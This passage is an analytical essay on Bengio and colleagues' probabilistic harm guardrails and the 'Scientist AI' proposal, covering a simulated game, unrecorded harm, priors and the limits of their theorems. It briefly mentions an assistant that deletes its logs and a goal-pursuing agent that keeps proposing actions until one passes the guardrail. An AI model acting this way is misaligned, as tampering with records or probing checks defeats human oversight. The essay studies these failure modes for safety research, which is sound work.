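Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails in a simulated game with ten possible actions. The average reward for an action depends on its known features and on a hidden list of ten zeros and ones, which the agent tries to infer from the rewards it receives. If a reward exceeds a threshold, the game "explodes" and ends, so pursuing high rewards conflicts with safety. Each game lasts at most 25 steps. The researchers ran 10,000 games for each guardrail setting and compared the results with those of a guardrail that used the weighted average and one that was given the hidden list.

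With α close to 1, the new guardrail rarely blocked anything and the agent often died. With α close to 0, it blocked almost everything, so the agent rarely died but earned little reward. In between, it did about as well as the weighted average, sometimes with more deaths and sometimes with fewer. Even with the cheating guardrail, many agents died when it allowed actions with up to a 10% chance of an explosion, because 25 actions at that limit have a 93% chance of causing at least one.

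The guarantee applies to very small values of α. The agent starts with equal weight on each of 1,024 possible hidden lists, so 95% confidence requires an α below about 0.005%. For actions that really had a 50% chance of causing an explosion, guardrails with a large α usually underestimated the danger. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution among their open problems.

The experiment fairly tests whether the guardrail can learn how the world works. It doesn't test whether a system can learn what harm is, because the researchers defined harm as a reward above the threshold and built this definition into every theory.

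### Harm that occurs and harm that is recorded

If the data include records of harm, the guardrail may learn to predict the records instead of the harm. Bengio and colleagues compare two theories that differ only in when H = 1. The true theory sets H = 1 when harm has occurred, and its rival does so when harm has been recorded. As long as the recording process works, both predict the same data, so their relative weights never change. If harm occurs and nobody records it, the data fit the rival better. More data therefore never favour the true theory, and a single recording failure can greatly reduce its weight.

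They partly solve this by making α small enough that the guardrail keeps both theories until the first failure. If the true theory counts tampering with the records as harm, the guardrail can then block the first attempt to tamper. This could protect the company from an assistant that learned to delete its logs.

It wouldn't help in world B, where the records have left out weakened complaints from the start. A theory that 2% of tasks are harmful and that the labels show every harm loses almost all its weight after 3,000 zeros, while the theory that no task is harmful predicts the zeros perfectly. A guardrail that treats the labels as observations of harm will therefore assign a probability close to 1 to the assistant being harmless.

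A guardrail that allows for unrecorded harm does better. Suppose one theory is that weakened complaints harm employees but reviewers never record the harm, and another is that weakened complaints do no harm. Both theories predict the same letters and the same zeros from reviewers, so if the first starts with a weight of 10% and the second with 90%, those weights stay the same however many tasks are observed. With an α of 0.4%, the guardrail keeps the first theory and blocks every weakened complaint it detects.

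But the same data are consistent with a theory that emails sent on Tuesdays do unrecorded harm. A guardrail that acted on every such theory would block everything, just as the only distribution-free limit on P(D) is 100%. This guardrail ignores the Tuesday theory only if the theory's prior weight is low enough. The prior therefore determines which unrecorded harms the guardrail protects against, and the zeros in the data can't correct a badly chosen prior.

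### Harm defined in ordinary language

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, by some of the same researchers, takes a different approach. Designers state H as a sentence, and the proposed system, called a Scientist AI, estimates how likely the sentence is to be true. The system's statements can use natural language, mathematics and computer code, so it can consider nearly any harm that people can describe. This removes much of the restriction that a fixed set of categories places on which harms can be expressed.

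The guardrail compares the odds of H if the system releases a prediction with the odds if it withholds it. Suppose H is "a person suffers a serious injury", and the system gives 70% weight to the reading that only physical injuries count and 30% to the reading that psychological ones count too. Suppose also that releasing the prediction would leave the probability of a physical injury at 0.1% but raise the probability of an injury of either kind from 0.1% to 10%. The weighted probability of H would then rise from 0.1% to about 3.1%, which multiplies the odds by about 32. A guardrail with a strict enough threshold would withhold the prediction, even though the system gives more weight to the reading under which releasing it adds no risk.

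This works only if the system hasn't confidently ruled out the reading the designers intended. The paper calls this condition semantic coverage and assumes that enough data and computation will achieve it. It supports the assumption with informal arguments and recommends testing, for example, whether the system answers paraphrases and translations consistently.

Even with semantic coverage, designers have to choose the sentence H. The paper leaves this choice unresolved. It says that an H able to withstand optimisation pressure would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself, but argues that H does not need to be perfect because it affects only the guardrail and the analysis of the system. During training, nothing rewards the system for making H more or less likely.

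This claim has merit. A system trained to avoid H may learn to cause harms just outside it, like the platform that Burnat and Davidson modelled. A system trained without reference to H has no such incentive, so it is less likely to cause the harms that H omits. This protection weakens if developers put the guardrail around a separate AI agent that pursues goals, as the paper allows, because an agent that keeps proposing actions until one passes will tend to find one whose harm H omits.

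The claim fails for a harm that no interpretation of H covers. For example, if H is "private data leaks outside the company", the guardrail would let through every weakened complaint in world B.

The paper's main theorem doesn't cover such harms either, because it defines a "dangerous" predictor as a version of the system that would raise the odds of H by more than a set amount despite the guardrail. The probability that training produces one is at most C × R, where R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among untrained ones with a similar error on the training objective, and C limits how much training can increase that share.

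The argument that R is small relies on H being hard to cause. In the paper's example, a chatbot can severely damage the mental health of 100 users only if the guardrail wrongly approves about 100 messages to each of them. If each mistake had a 1% chance and the mistakes were independent, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. The paper offers this as an illustration, since the theorem doesn't assume independence. But a harm outside H requires no mistakes. A perfectly accurate predictor would report that a weakened complaint does not leak private data.

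If H is an event that the system's predictions cannot affect, such as "a large asteroid hits the Earth this year", then no predictor is dangerous in the paper's sense. The theorem holds, and the probability of a dangerous predictor is zero, whatever else the system does. The paper acknowledges that its framework is vacuous in such a case.

The guardrail also depends on the assumption that withholding a prediction is safe. If it blocked every complaint the assistant drafted, some employees might not complain at all, and the unsafe equipment would stay in use. The paper notes that situations where withholding a prediction is risky need a separate analysis.

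Designers could try to avoid omissions by making H as broad as D, for example "something happens that well-informed people would call harmful". This definition is usable, and a system that interpreted it correctly might flag weakened complaints before anyone at the company had thought of them. But the system's estimate would depend on its prior and on whether its training data contained enough evidence about what people regard as harmful. According to the paper, its theorems do not settle whether the data would let even an ideal system recognise the relevant hazards. If the system estimated that 2% of the company's tasks were harmful, nobody could use the 3,000 zeros to confirm or refute that estimate.
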